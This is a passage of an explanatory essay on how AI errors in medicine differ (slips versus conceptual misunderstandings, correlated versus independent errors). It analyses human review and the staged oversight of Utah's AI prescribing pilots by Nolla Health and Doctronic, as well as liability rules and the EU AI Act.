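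This works only if the pharmacist's misses are independent. A pharmacist who doesn't know about the kidney rule either will let all 200 errors through. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that this could happen with real systems, because a model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. For example, doctors sometimes fixate on a first impression, and models have shown similar behaviour. But doctors and models may not do this with the same patients, so the paper recommends that hospitals test both on the same cases and measure how much their errors overlap.

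### Errors that come all at once

Two systems can have the same average number of errors but very different worst cases. If each of 10,000 patients has an independent 2 per cent chance of a wrong dose, the expected number of errors is 200, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The total will almost always be between 160 and 240. Now suppose that a system applies one rule to every patient, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that the rule is wrong. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. The standard deviation is

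10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1,400

Few wrong rules would affect every patient, so this is an extreme case. But even a weak correlation between errors greatly increases the standard deviation. If the correlation between any two patients' errors is ρ, the standard deviation is 14 × √(1 + 9,999ρ), so a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 14 to about 141.

Whether the larger spread matters depends on how the harm from errors adds up. If each error does the same harm however many others there are, the two systems are equally bad on average. But a hospital that could treat 200 overdoses in a year could not treat 10,000, so the average number of errors isn't enough to compare the systems.

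Replacing many doctors with one AI system can increase the spread in this way. Suppose 100 doctors each treat 100 of the 10,000 patients, and each doctor has a separate 2 per cent chance of following a wrong rule. The expected number of errors is again 200, but the standard deviation is 140, a tenth of the figure for a single system that applies one rule to every patient.

Conceptual errors don't always produce such a large spread. The kidney-blind system is known to have its gap, and about 2 per cent of patients have kidney disease, so its total also stays close to 200. The spread in the extreme example is large because we don't know whether the shared rule is wrong. A repeated slip could have the same effect, for instance if a software update made the slipping system misplace the decimal point for every patient. Knowing whether a system's errors repeat, and for which patients, is therefore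 more useful for deciding how far to trust it than knowing whether they are slips.

### What human reviewers notice

The invented catch rates of 90 and 30 per cent assume that people spot slips much more easily than misunderstandings. Medical evidence for this is mixed, because doctors seem fairly good at noticing faulty reasoning, at least compared with AI checkers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors and two AI checkers reviewed the same 100 AI-drafted messages to patients.

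| Errors flagged | Physicians | First AI checker | Second AI checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Communication and readability | 16 | 37 | 32 |

There was no independent list of the errors in the messages, so these counts don't show what share of them each reviewer caught. The physicians may have been more tolerant of unclear writing. They also flagged many more departures from the proper workflow, which an AI could make without misunderstanding any medicine.

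*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared physicians with models at finding errors in clinical notes. The physicians consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies between cause and effect that the models often missed. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini overlooked a recommended treatment that did not fit earlier findings about the patient's circulation. The models also often identified the right type of error but placed it in a neighbouring sentence, which the physicians rarely did.

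People who are still learning a subject are in a weaker position. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) studied a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students in Munich. GPT-4 received the correct solutions and wrote feedback on each answer. Two of the researchers checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167, or 7 per cent.

Herklotz and colleagues divide these errors by how easily a student could notice them. Ten students correctly wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but their feedback gave the correct answer as 30 cents. Most students would presumably see that they had been right. In another question, a variable was 1 if a household had any children and 0 if it had none, but the feedback to 30 students treated it as the number of children. A beginner could easily believe this explanation.

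The researchers did not test which errors the students noticed. In a survey, 93 per cent of those who said they had taken the mock exam called the feedback useful. They could have noticed the errors and still found the feedback useful, since 93 per cent of it was correct.

Errors were most common where students were least able to detect them. Feedback on wrong answers contained an error 11 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for feedback on right answers, and a student who has just got a question wrong is poorly placed to judge an explanation of it.

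Whether an error was a slip did not alone determine how easy it was to spot. The most common error, with 34 cases, was in a question about quartiles. An earlier exercise had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one. Since it had the correct solution and could presumably read both tables, this was probably a repeated slip. Herklotz and colleagues count ignored information among the errors that students could spot more easily, but a student who was unsure about quartiles might still have believed the feedback.

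The same results support the argument that predictable errors are easier to contain. Errors about the table and the children make up 64 of the 167, so rewriting the instructions for two of the 38 questions might have removed more than a third of all errors. But the researchers knew which instructions to rewrite only because they had read all the feedback.

Omissions are probably as hard for human experts to notice as for step-checking models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences connected with AI-written medical notes. The rate of invented statements was 1.47 per cent, and the rate of omissions was 3.45 per cent.

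The type of error may also help predict how serious its consequences will be, though the evidence is limited. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44 per cent of the invented statements could affect diagnosis or treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes how a Japanese hospital applied Asgari and colleagues' scale to its own AI-written discharge summaries. The hospital rated five of six outright fabrications as major, compared with five of 12 errors about context. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

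*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the reasoning traces of 17 models. Reviewers found 93 errors and rated 27 as low in severity, 56 as medium and 10 as high. They rated none as critical, meaning likely to harm a patient directly. Common errors included stopping the search for information too soon and settling on a diagnosis too early. It is hard to tell whether these are slips, because a doctor who stops looking after finding one fracture may know that patients can have two.

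The kind of error matters more clearly when someone tries to fix the system. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) found that giving models a worked example reduced many of their errors in medical calculations but could not fix their arithmetic. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study that linked more than 64 per cent of medical hallucinations to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds more widely, training models on more medical facts would not fix most of these errors.

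### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is running a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. They review prescriptions for patients 101 to 500 afterwards, then check a weekly sample.

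Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 500 cases. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent. The result would therefore rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. After 100 cases without an error, the limit would be about 3 per cent. Both limits assume that the physicians notice every error and that later cases resemble the early ones.

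An error rate below 0.6 per cent can still include a serious misunderstanding. If the AI always chooses the wrong treatment for a group that makes up one in 1,000 patients, there is a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 patients will include nobody from that group and the review will miss the misunderstanding. The review would be just as likely to miss scattered slips of the same frequency.

If the AI is later used in a state where that group makes up one patient in 20, its misunderstanding will affect 5 per cent of patients, whereas the slip will probably still affect one in 1,000. The early results were accurate for Utah, but they would be a poor guide to how many patients the misunderstanding affects in the new state.

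Sampling takes a long time to find a rare error. If physicians check 10 per cent of prescriptions, the first affected patient they check will on average be the tenth to receive the wrong treatment. If one patient in 1,000 is affected, the AI will have treated about 10,000 patients by then. If the physicians recognise the error only 30 per cent of the time, that number rises to about 33,000. But once they recognise it, Nolla can stop the AI from treating the whole group.

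Published accounts of the review differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly reviews in the last. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter rules at the start, when two independent physicians approve every prescription. To advance, a pilot must show at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians audit at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review.

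The hard stops require the AI to refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It can prescribe only a few low-risk creams and gels, which limits the harm from the errors that remain. These rules cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The severity rule also depends partly on the AI's own assessment of the patient, so an AI that underestimates severe acne could treat patients whom the rule should exclude.

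A system could meet the 95 per cent requirement and still have a serious misunderstanding. If it was wrong about every patient in a group making up 4 per cent of the total, it could still agree with physicians 96 per cent of the time. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of Nolla's recommendations. Nothing suggests that Nolla's disagreements form such a group, but the agreement rate isn't enough to rule it out. Someone would have to check whether the patients in those cases had anything in common.

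Doctronic's pilot, which began earlier, shows how hard it is to interpret agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended a renewal in 72 per cent of requests during the first five months. The first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommendations, so the second sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases the first had not approved.

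This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician did not review renewals that the first had approved. If the AI and the first physician shared a misunderstanding, nobody would have found it. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a clinician, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more of these requests, which would save physicians' time but could weaken a useful safeguard.

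Utah records how serious the disagreements are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, all of them fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings follow the view that errors should be judged by the harm they do. They would not show whether several minor disagreements had the same cause, and that cause might do more harm to another patient.

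One change to the Doctronic pilot deals with this problem more directly. Originally, the whole system could move to its next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The list had about 190 drugs, so some might have come up once or not at all. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance. If physicians found no errors in a group, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 1.2 per cent. Good results in other groups could no longer hide a misunderstanding about one group, but physicians could still miss a misunderstanding about a single rarely used drug.

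The main dispute is about what happens when physicians stop approving each prescription in advance. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answers the objection only for the first phase. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently in real patient populations. The calculations above support that argument, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement for a small group is zero.

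### What the law requires

Utah's rules on responsibility don't depend on the kind of error. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and the company must either carry insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. A patient can seek the same remedies whether the harm came from a misplaced decimal point or a wrong rule.

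Utah can relax its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device. If it is, it may have needed review by the federal Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began. Utah's AI office says its pilots don't interfere with the agency's authority, but that doesn't settle whether the AI is a medical device.

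The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include the AI in many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much. Neither article distinguishes slips from conceptual errors. The kidney-blind system would perform very consistently, because it would make the same errors for the same patients every time. Article 13 is more relevant to that fault, because it requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people.
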